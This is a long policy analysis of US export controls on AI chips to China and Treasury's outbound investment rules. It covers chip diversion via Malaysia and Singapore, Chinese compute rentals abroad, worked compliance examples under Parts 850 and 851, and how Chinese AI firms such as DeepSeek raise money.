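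The Megaspeed case shows how chips could pass through third countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the other 50,000 allegedly went to China.

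Re-exporting chips from Malaysia would be a simple route, because the country doesn't require a licence to import AI chips and, until July 2025, didn't require a permit to re-export American ones. But a shortfall in a stock count doesn't show where the chips went. The US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory.

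Malaysia's trade minister said on November 10, 2026 that Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reported that by November 13 the trade ministry denied having cleared the company and was checking with customs whether it had re-exported any chips. The police had been looking into chip diversion more broadly since April 2025, but the home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence for the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

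Malaysian customs officers have caught some shipments. In June 2026 they seized 72 server units at Kuala Lumpur airport that were declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The headline price is in Singapore dollars, about US$13 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure in October. Together the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap in the trade data.

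In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had travelled from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia. Its government said it didn't know where the servers had gone next, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026 it charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported. Singapore's authorities complained that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States during their 2025 inquiry into Megaspeed and other companies.

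Nvidia went further than the new rule required. It told manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The halt may last only until Nvidia and its partners work out how to comply.

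Malaysia lacks the records it needs to enforce an American rule. In mid-November it said it would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). On December 1 it was asking Washington for the names of the companies importing the chips, CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported.

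These controls are expensive for the third country even before anyone proves a case. Data centres made up 43.9% of Malaysia's approved investment in the first half of 2026, and bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects. Under the new rule, governments that tolerate evasion also risk American import restrictions, further licence rules and blacklisting.

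American export enforcement is small compared with the trade it polices. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. CNAS also proposed software that would let a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China. This would replace much of the guesswork about detection rates, because missing chips would be detected without an informant.

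### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese developer that can rent a chip in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle one. Epoch AI left rented chips out of its smuggling estimate because renting them was generally legal at the time. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide 1.03 million H100-equivalents, making them the largest single source of Chinese compute, ahead of domestic chips. Southeast Asia contributes most, and the biggest variable is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American cloud company Oracle operates with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

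ChinaTalk calls this the least certain part of its total. It had to multiply the known projects by a factor for undiscovered ones, and none of the four big American cloud companies would disclose how much of their compute Chinese customers use.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to distant data centres. A reader objected that distance matters little for training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The objection is sound, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data inside the same building. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Chinese companies using data centres in the region to train their models.

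Governments can cut off rented chips much faster than they can recover smuggled ones. If the November rule ended all rentals, Chinese companies' compute would fall from about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million. That would delay them by roughly three months, about as long as ending all smuggling would. The real effect will be smaller, because BIS may grant licences and companies can spread their rentals over small sites. Oracle is exempt from the licences for Malaysia because its headquarters are in America, but it still needs a licence to serve Chinese customers. ByteDance, however, could claim the exemption for its recommendation systems, which are among the world's largest.

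### What the controls cost China, and whether they help Huawei

Smuggling and renting show how much compute gets past the controls, and H20 sales can be used to estimate part of what the controls still withhold. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American limits, and it has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 ban and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The same sum would have bought 720,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the price in two of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, or about 410,000 at the $44,000 retail price.

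The limits deprived China of between 190,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents on these purchases alone. The loss falls mainly on training. ChinaTalk points out that the H20, despite its slower arithmetic, is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model for customers because of its fast memory. The figure also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies would have ordered if they had been free to buy the best ones.

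Smuggled chips also cost more, so a developer can buy fewer with the same money. Epoch AI lists one order of about 2,000 chips, worth roughly $50 million at manufacturers' prices, that sold for $103 million, and another worth $180 million that sold for $230 million. Nvidia doesn't help buyers when smuggled chips fail, though according to ChinaTalk, other engineers may be able to repair them.

Jensen Huang, by contrast, has argued that letting Nvidia sell in China would keep the country dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). On this view, each chip that Washington withholds gives a Chinese chipmaker a customer, and the revenue and experience help it improve its next design. Huang has a commercial interest in the argument, but evidence supports it. Huawei overtook Nvidia in China within a year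 of the H20 restrictions, and ChinaTalk attributes about 700,000 of China's 904,000 domestic H100-equivalents to Huawei. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon have each sold well over 100,000 chips too.

Chinese developers have begun to train models on Chinese chips. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 had used Chinese hardware, but in 2026 Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

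The disagreement is over what limits Chinese chip production. If Chinese chipmakers lack customers, American controls help by giving them some. If they lack high-bandwidth memory and working chips from SMIC, new customers mostly add to the backlog of orders. Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, and the ratio may be shrinking, which suggests that supplies are the limit. Higher revenue could still pay for better factories later, and a few years of data aren't enough to rule that out.

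Beijing's own choices further weaken Huang's case. Washington lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, so permission to sell it didn't restore the dependence Huang had in mind. His supporters can reply that Beijing turned to domestic chips because the earlier controls had shown how easily Washington could cut it off. If so, Huawei would keep much of its protected market even if Washington dropped the controls, and China would gain compute without becoming dependent again.

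## Testing whether an investment abroad is allowed

A company that wants to ship advanced chips to China applies to BIS for a licence, but an American fund that wants to buy shares in a Chinese AI company has no equivalent office to apply to. Its lawyers work through a series of legal tests instead, and the fund is liable if they get the answer wrong.

### The order, the regulations and the statute

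The tests began with Executive Order 14105, President Biden's 2023 order on outbound investment. According to the preamble to the U.S. Treasury Department's final rule, he found that some American investments could speed up China's work on technology for its military, intelligence and surveillance services, so he declared a national emergency. Treasury wrote the detailed regulations, known as Part 850 after their place in the federal code, which took effect in January 2025.

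The programme relied on a national emergency, which lapses unless the president renews it every year, so a later president could have ended the programme by doing nothing. The COINS Act gave the programme its own basis in statute, as HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains. The Act did not change what investors may do until Treasury rewrote its regulations.

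Treasury proposed the rewritten version, Part 851, in October 2026. The public can comment on it until December 7, and the final rule is due by March 2027. Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) notes that the new rules won't apply to past deals and that Part 850 stays in force in the meantime. Investors who want to buy into a company that Part 851 would put off limits therefore have a reason to close quickly.

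Part 851 would cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, four of the five countries that the Act added alongside China. The Act included the fifth, Venezuela, only for as long as the Maduro government lasted, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). None of the five has leading AI companies.

### Who is investing

Part 850 applies to any "US person", which means a US citizen or permanent resident wherever they live, a company organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. This includes a Chinese engineer who invests her savings while in California on a work visa.

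The rule also covers foreign companies that Americans control, usually by holding more than half of the votes or, in the case of a fund, by managing it. The American parent must report the foreign company's notifiable deals as if they were its own and take all reasonable steps to prevent the banned ones. An American firm therefore can't avoid the rule by investing through a subsidiary in Hong Kong.

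Americans who work for foreign companies outside American control have a lighter duty. Under Part 850, an American executive at a Dutch company must not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for a US person, but she can recuse herself and let her colleagues decide. According to Rhodium Group, Part 851 would also require such executives to personally notify Treasury of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. Rhodium expects this extra duty to complicate recusals.

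### Who the target is

The rule restricts investment in "covered foreign persons", which are usually Chinese companies doing work on Treasury's list. Under Part 850, a company counts as Chinese if it has its registration, headquarters or principal place of business in China. A company elsewhere also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, voting rights or board votes.

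Another test applies to holding companies. Baker McKenzie's *US Treasury Department Issues Proposed Rules Restricting US Outbound Investment* explains that under Treasury's 2024 draft, a parent company is covered if it has a stake in a covered company that accounts for more than 50% of one of several of the parent's financial measures, such as revenue or operating costs. Without this test, a Chinese AI company could raise American money through a foreign parent that did no AI work of its own.

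Part 851 would extend the definition in two ways. It would cover a company if a Chinese person could direct its management "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise", even with a small shareholding. A company's principal place of business could also be wherever it does most of its business, whereas Part 850 uses the place from which managers run the company. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury wants to avoid a repeat of its trouble with Manus, the start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore.

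### What the target develops

Treasury originally planned to sort AI systems by use alone, restricting those for military or surveillance work. In 2024 it added training compute as a second criterion, as Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment* describes. Part 850 uses both criteria and covers a system that meets either one. The proposal drops both and bans investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", or SI system, which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, whether or not it outperforms people.

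| AI system the Chinese company develops | Part 850 (in force) | Part 851 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| For military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mostly on biological sequences such as DNA | Banned | Banned |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notify Treasury | Banned |
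| For cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots | Notify Treasury | Banned |
| Any other | No duty | Banned |

According to Rhodium Group, the new definition includes anything that runs on a model, from agent software to humanoid robots, self-driving cars and drones. Part 850 made AI for the "control of robotic systems" notifiable without defining the phrase.

The Act can also cover companies that don't develop AI. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) lists five sectors in which the Act lets Treasury set technical limits: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Treasury has proposed adding biotechnology. In chips, Part 851 would ban investment in makers of high-bandwidth memory, the component Huawei most lacks, and would require investors to report stakes in companies that develop or produce chips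 the bans don't cover.

A deal that would otherwise only have to be reported to the government can be banned if the target company is on a government blacklist. Part 850 uses lists such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign companies subject to special export restrictions. The proposed Part 851 adds the 1260H list, on which the Pentagon names companies it considers tied to China's military, and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. It would also apply when only the target's subsidiary or affiliate is listed. Since Part 851 would ban all AI deals, the added lists would mainly affect investments in ordinary chips.

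### Which kinds of deal count

Part 850 covers purchases of shares and of rights that convert into shares, joint ventures, new businesses that an American sets up in China, and loans that give the lender something an ordinary bank wouldn't get, such as a board seat or a share of the profits. It also covers an American's investment in a foreign fund if the American knows that the fund will probably invest in Chinese companies in the listed sectors and the fund then does.

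Publicly traded shares and index funds are exempt. An American can still buy Alibaba shares in New York, although Alibaba trains some of China's strongest models. Treasury's exemption is easier to understand given that a buyer on the exchange usually pays another shareholder, and gives Alibaba neither new funds nor advice. The exemption no longer applies if the buyer gets rights beyond the normal protections for small shareholders.

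Passive investors in a fund, called limited partners, are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million or have a contract that keeps their money out of restricted deals. Part 850 has no general minimum for direct purchases. Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that Part 851 would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. That threshold would spare many individuals who put small sums into a friend's start-up.

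### What the investor has to find out

An investor who concludes that a deal is notifiable may go ahead but must tell Treasury within 30 days after closing. There is no form or ordinary licence for a banned deal, although the government can exempt individual deals in the national interest.

Part 850 treats an investor as knowing a fact about a deal if they were aware that it was very probably true, or if a reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. Because avoiding the subject offers no protection, an American fund questions the target, reads public sources, and asks for written guarantees in the contract. A fund that discovers after closing that its deal was covered has 30 days from the discovery to report it.

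Compute thresholds are awkward to check in this way, because few Chinese developers publish how many operations they used. The investor can estimate the number from facts that a developer may be more willing to share:

operations = number of chips × operations per second at rated speed × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually sustain, and it is often the least certain of the four.

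The COINS Act requires Treasury to create a public database of covered companies and a procedure for answering investors' questions. The answers won't be binding and the database won't be complete, so investors will still need to do their own checks, according to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*. Under Part 850, Treasury has already answered more than 50 frequently asked questions in general terms.

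Staffing may limit how much help investors get. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Treasury requested under $10 million, with authority to hire seven civilian staff. Skadden expects the advisory procedure to be narrow.

### Three invented deals

**A venture fund and a Beijing laboratory.** A California fund wants to pay $20 million for 8% of a private Beijing company that sells a general-purpose chatbot. The company reports that it trained its largest model on 2,000 H100s for 73 days. At 40% utilisation:

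2,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × (73 × 86,400) ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

The fund is a US person, the laboratory is Chinese, and a purchase of private shares is a covered deal. The model was trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, which is between 10^23 and 10^25, so Part 850 allows the investment but requires a notice within 30 days of closing. The answer would change if the chips had run at 80% of their rated speed, which would put the model at the 10^25 limit, or if the model had been trained mostly on DNA sequences, because the limit for biological data is 10^24.

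Part 851 would make all of these calculations unnecessary. The laboratory develops an AI system, so the fund can't invest.

**A company in Singapore with a Chinese founder.** An American software company plans to invest $5 million in a start-up that is registered in Singapore and has its management and research staff there. The start-up trained an accounting model in Singapore with 3 × 10^23 operations. Its founder, a Chinese citizen, owns 30% of the shares. All Chinese shareholders together own 45% and control less than half of the board. A sales subsidiary in Hangzhou accounts for 40% of the start-up's revenue and costs. A contract with the other shareholders lets the founder choose the chief executive and set the budget.

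The start-up isn't Chinese under Part 850 because it falls short of 50% on every measure, so the American company can invest without notifying anyone, even though the model is above the 10^23 threshold. Under Part 851, the contract probably gives a Chinese citizen the power to direct management, so the start-up would be covered and the investment banned. A lawyer would now have to ask for the shareholders' agreement as well as the list of shareholders.

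Suppose a Dutch manufacturer with no American owners is buying 15% of a Shenzhen company that designs ordinary chips for power supplies, and the executive in charge of the purchase is an American citizen. Part 850 makes an investment in such a chip designer notifiable, but only for US persons and the companies they control. The executive doesn't have to report the deal and can keep directing it.

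Under Part 851 she would have to notify Treasury herself. If an affiliate of the Shenzhen company also appeared on the 1260H list, she would not be allowed to direct the deal at all. The Dutch company could still go ahead without her. It might also give her job to someone who isn't American. Rhodium Group lists the risk that companies come to see US persons as liabilities among the concerns about the proposal.

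### The first fine

Treasury issued the programme's first penalty in July 2026 and announced it on October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). It fined Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, $200,000 for failing to notify it of an investment. On April 19, 2025, a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Treasury discovered the investment through its regular monitoring of compliance and the market, according to the text of the announcement in *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

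Amidi's investment was legal, but it did not file the required form and paid a penalty of more than twice the amount invested. The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) gives the fixed sum for 2025 as $377,700, so Amidi paid a little over half of the maximum. For the $20 million Beijing deal, the maximum would be $40 million. A person who breaks the rule wilfully can face a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

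Part 851 would have gone further and barred Amidi's fund from making the same investment, because the amount was above the $50,000 floor and Noematrix develops AI systems.

A single fine is weak evidence of how many investors ignore the rule. The U.S. Treasury Department's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. Treasury has also been monitoring deals that investors didn't report or that might have been illegal. The number of notifications may be low because investors are avoiding Chinese AI and chip companies, because most deals are exempt, or because many go unreported. Nobody has estimated the share of unreported deals that Treasury detects, the way Epoch AI did for smuggled chips.

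### The case for a flat ban and the case against it

The main argument for dropping the thresholds is that they age quickly. Rhodium Group describe the change as a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to pick out the advanced models. The estimate that better methods cut the compute for a given capability sixfold a year makes it possible to check this. By October 2026, 1.8 years after Part 850 took effect, a developer would have needed only about 4 × 10^23 operations to match what 10^25 had achieved at the start:

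10^25 / 6^1.8 ≈ 4 × 10^23

If the Beijing laboratory in the first example used up-to-date methods, its model would be about as capable as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in January 2025. The fund would only have to file a notice, even though that is more than ten times the limit for a ban. At the slower 1.7-fold annual pace that OpenAI's researchers measured for image classifiers, the compute needed to match a January 2025 model trained with 10^25 operations would still have fallen to about 4 × 10^24.

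A ban is also easier to apply, because investors don't have to guess at a developer's utilisation and a laboratory can't stay below a limit by distilling a stronger model. Timing is another argument for a ban. Venture funds buy into companies when their models are small, and their money and contacts help to build the larger ones. By the time a laboratory passes 10^25 operations, its early American backers have done most of what the rule is meant to prevent. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours tougher measures against Beijing, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as a transfer of technology can.

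However, a flat ban treats a frontier laboratory the same as a company that makes an AI scheduling app for dentists. Almost every new software company now uses an AI model, and many modify one, so the rule could bar American venture funds from nearly all Chinese technology start-ups. Its supporters can answer that Washington wants to deny China general skill in building AI, and that a company making an app for dentists may go on to build something else. But that reasoning would also justify banning investment in most of the Chinese economy.

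The ban would also deprive Treasury of information. Officials learn from notices which Chinese companies are attracting American money and who is investing, but under Part 851 they would no longer receive notices about AI developers. If other investors replaced the Americans, Washington would lose this information without reducing the companies' funding.

Opponents of outbound investment rules in general argue that sanctions and export controls already deal with the risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters reply that China pushes foreign companies to hand over technology, and that new measures are needed to protect market-based competition. Export controls do have a gap, since they don't cover an investor's money or contacts.

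On October 24, two days after the proposal, China's commerce ministry also objected and urged Washington to drop it. The News International's *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026) reports that Beijing has signalled possible countermeasures.

Regulators could keep the thresholds but lower them on a schedule. If the 10^25 limit had fallen sixfold a year, it would have been about 1.7 × 10^24 in January 2026 and would reach 2.8 × 10^23 in January 2027, and the Beijing deal would be illegal today. But the right rate is hard to choose. With a 1.7-fold yearly decline, the limit would now be about 3.6 × 10^24. With a ninefold decline, it would be below 1.5 × 10^23, close to the level at which Part 850 requires a notice. Investors would also still have to estimate the model's training compute, which the developer keeps private.

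Treasury is therefore justified in changing the thresholds as they become outdated, but that doesn't by itself require a ban covering every AI system. The argument about early investment supports a ban better, because no compute limit can identify a small company that will later train a large model. Treasury could partly answer the objection that a ban is too broad by exempting companies that only adapt other developers' models for ordinary commercial uses. It would then have to define "ordinary", and the flat ban was meant to end the need for such distinctions.

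### Whether allies have followed

American investors would be at less of a disadvantage if other rich countries had similar rules, and the COINS Act encourages officials to press for them. The European Union has gone furthest. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, going back to 2021. The review was meant to collect information and did not ban any investments.

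Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine some purchases abroad that have a British connection, though Parliament wrote it mainly for foreign takeovers in Britain. Japan has concentrated on protecting technology within its borders. Neither country has a rule like Part 850 that requires its investors to report or avoid Chinese AI deals as a class.

According to Rhodium Group, European and other foreign firms face no restrictions on the biotechnology deals that American drug companies would have to give up. It expects the US government to use the economic security clauses in its trade agreements to press its partners to adopt matching rules.

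## Judging whether losing foreign investors slows a company

A ban on American investment deprives a Chinese AI company only of what its American backers would have supplied and nobody else will. Cash is the easiest part to replace. A venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young private companies and hopes to sell them later at a profit, also offers contacts, advice and the benefit of its reputation. Supporters of limits on outbound investment think a Chinese start-up would miss these more than the cash.

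### What comes with the money

| What an investor supplies | What it does for the company | Who else could supply it to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Pays for chips and salaries | Any other investor |
| Introductions | Lead to customers, suppliers and the next round's investors | Large Chinese technology companies and state funds, mostly within China |
| Hiring help | Finds senior staff, some of them abroad | Chinese funds, with less reach overseas |
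| Management advice | Saves first-time founders from common mistakes | Experienced Chinese funds |
| Reputation | Persuades other investors that the company is good | A state fund, or the company's own products once they succeed |
| Later buyers | Let early investors sell their shares | Hong Kong's stock market |

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that 91% of the American deals it counted in Chinese AI came at the venture capital stages, when a company has few customers and little reputation. According to KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, an account of the CSET study, intangible benefits often set American investments apart.

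An investor's reputation may help a company attract other funding. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, CSET analyst Ngor Luong (2024) said that an investment by Intel Capital, the chipmaker's venture arm, raised the profile of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company, and that a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai then put in more money. Luong warned that without American expertise and networks, Chinese AI companies might struggle to find investors for their prototypes. But the Zhuhai firm might have invested anyway, since both investors may have liked Easy Tech for the same reasons.

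A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let a be the American money, m the extra money that each American dollar attracts, r the money that replaces it, and n the extra money that each replacement dollar attracts:

funds lost = a × (1 + m) − r × (1 + n)

Suppose a start-up plans to spend $100 million on chips. An American fund offers $5 million of it, and other investors will add $10 million because they trust the American fund's judgement, so m is 2. A ban then blocks the American fund, and a little-known local fund replaces its $5 million but attracts no other investors, leaving the start-up $10 million short. If methods improve sixfold a year, having 10% less compute puts the start-up about three weeks behind. If other investors trust the local fund as much as the American one, the start-up loses nothing.

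The calculation leaves out advice and hiring. If an American partner helps the company recruit an engineer who raises its yearly efficiency gain from 6-fold to 6.6-fold, the improvement is worth as much as 10% more compute after a year. Officials can't see this benefit in any record of the deal, so the supporters' best argument is hard to test.

### Counting American money

CSET took its figures from Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. Between 2015 and 2021, 167 American investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies, 17% of the 2,299 deals in the data. Those deals brought 251 companies $40.2 billion, or 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised.

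The $40.2 billion is the total from every investor in deals that included Americans, though readers often take it as the American contribution, as KrASIA did. CSET doesn't know how much of it came from Americans. If they supplied a quarter, their share of all the money invested would be about 9%.

Deals that included an American investor were also larger, averaging about $100 million compared with $37 million for the rest. Supporters of the rule can argue that the American investors' reputations drew in other money, but it is just as possible that American funds picked companies that were already raising a lot.

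CSET's count stops in 2021. The newest figures, from the data company PitchBook, cover all foreign investors and don't show Americans separately. Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*, give total venture investment in Chinese AI and the share of it in deals with at least one foreign investor. The last column of the table shows the product of the two.

| Year | Venture investment in Chinese AI | Share in deals with a foreign investor | Value of those deals |
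|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | up to 10% | up to $2.3 billion |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | $0.7 billion |
| 2026, to April 12 | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | $2.0 billion |

The two sources can't be joined into one series. In PitchBook's data, the share of all foreigners peaked at 10%, while CSET found Americans alone in deals worth 37% of the total. PitchBook also lists about 6,000 deals for 2016 to 2021, more than twice as many as Crunchbase has for a slightly longer period. The differences may come partly from how each database classifies the Chinese arm of an American firm and partly from how each defines an AI company.

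Individual database entries can also be wrong. PitchBook records a $700 million venture round for DeepSeek in August 2025, but several news reports describe the company's June 2026 round as its first from outside investors.

### A fall that began before the rule

Venture investment in Chinese AI fell 48% in 2022, to $12.1 billion, before President Biden signed the outbound investment order in August 2023. By the end of 2023 it was down two-thirds from its peak, and the regulations were still more than a year from taking effect.

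Foreign investors pulled back further than Chinese ones. If deals with a foreign investor made up 9.5% of the total in 2021, their value fell from about $2.2 billion that year to $0.3 billion in 2023. Had the foreign share stayed at 9.5%, the shrinking market alone would have cut their value to about $0.7 billion, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall. The other quarter reflects the sharper foreign pullback, with some investors perhaps leaving because they expected a ban.

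Luong's testimony suggests several domestic causes for the shrinking market. The economy had slowed, and local governments carried so much debt that the state-backed funds they sponsor raised 35% less in 2022 than in 2021. Beijing had also campaigned against what it called the "disorderly expansion of capital". American chip controls, imposed in October 2022, gave investors another reason to doubt Chinese AI companies.

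The value of deals with a foreign investor more than doubled between its low in 2023 and 2025, the rule's first year, though part of that rise may have come in 2024. Global investors had begun to look at China again after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. The increase in deal value doesn't prove that Americans kept investing, because European, Gulf or Singaporean funds could have replaced them. The jump in early 2026 comes from few deals. One $2 billion round for Rokid, which makes augmented-reality gadgets, was more than a fifth of all the money raised in that period, so the foreign share depends heavily on who joined two or three rounds.

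### Beijing's limits on American money

From the spring of 2026, American investors also faced restrictions from China. Bloomberg reported on April 24 that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, and other regulators had told several private technology companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. Moonshot AI and StepFun received the instruction, according to people familiar with the matter. Regulators also decided that ByteDance should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

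Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved to Singapore. According to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, Chinese founders responded by dropping plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise money from American and European investors.

Beijing has also made it harder to list "red chips", companies registered overseas that hold Chinese businesses, on the Hong Kong exchange. Chinese start-ups used this structure for two decades to raise foreign money, much of it from American pension funds and university endowments. StepFun has been unwinding its overseas entities to qualify for a listing, which could take months and bring a large tax bill. The policy has exceptions. In June, regulators approved a Hong Kong listing for Momenta, a self-driving company registered offshore (Qi, 2026, *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*).

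Since both governments now discourage the same deals, a fall in American investment after April 2026 can't be attributed to US policy alone. China's policy may also weaken the reputation argument, because having an American shareholder could deter Chinese investors when the planning agency disapproves of American money.

### Who pays instead

The Chinese state is the oldest substitute for foreign investors. Its main tool is the government guidance fund, a pool of public and private money that invests in industries the government favours. According to Luong, officials usually set a target size for a fund and contribute 20% to 30% of it to attract other investors, many of them state-owned companies and banks. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* cites an estimate that such funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, money that private investment figures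 leave out.

The government has since launched a national fund of about 1 trillion yuan (roughly $148 billion) for young technology companies, according to Digital Today. It covers more than AI. If it follows the usual pattern, the state would contribute 200 to 300 billion yuan and the rest would depend on finding partners. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018.

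Luong describes corruption, waste and poor coordination in the state guidance funds. Some regions, for example, set up AI funds although they had few AI companies. A start-up that replaces an experienced venture firm with one of these funds gets the money and perhaps little else. However, a state investor can improve a start-up's reputation, because Chinese funds look to the government for signals about where to invest.

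Chinese technology companies have become large investors as well, and private money has grown quickly. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, up 185% from a year earlier, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. PitchBook's total for about the same months is much lower but still nearly equals the total for all of 2025. Chinese investors also put more venture capital into AI companies worldwide in 2025 ($17.2 billion) than AI companies in China received ($13.9 billion), according to the OECD.

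Hong Kong's stock market gives early investors a way to sell their shares. Over eight days in January 2026, four Chinese AI and chip companies listed there and raised a combined $2.4 billion. Two of them, Zhipu (now also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, develop large models.

Listing also lets Americans invest again, because the outbound rule exempts publicly traded shares. Treasury clarified in December 2025 that the exemption extends to follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells new shares of a class that already trades. Skadden adds that an American bank may briefly hold shares while it manages an initial offering. So a Chinese AI company that is too advanced for an American venture fund to back before it lists can sell newly issued shares to that fund afterward, provided the fund gets no special rights.

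Gulf and European funds remain possible sources of investment, and PitchBook's foreign totals include them. The American rule mostly doesn't apply to these funds, but it can apply to Americans who invest in them. Sidley's *U.S. Outbound Investment Regulations* (2025), a law firm's note, describes a "tug of war" between American investors, who want a contract that keeps their money out of restricted Chinese deals, and fund managers, who resist the extra work of checking every deal.

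### How DeepSeek and Moonshot raised their money

DeepSeek had no American investors to lose. High-Flyer, the hedge fund its founder Liang Wenfeng also started, provided all its funding until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek built the models that made it famous without venture capitalists' money, introductions or advice.

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and the national AI investment fund 1 billion, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported that a luggage maker that had invested indirectly later confirmed the size of the round in a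 regulatory filing.

The terms gave most investors little influence. They invested through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling, according to a report relayed in Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. Only the state fund invested directly, had voting rights and could sell at any time.

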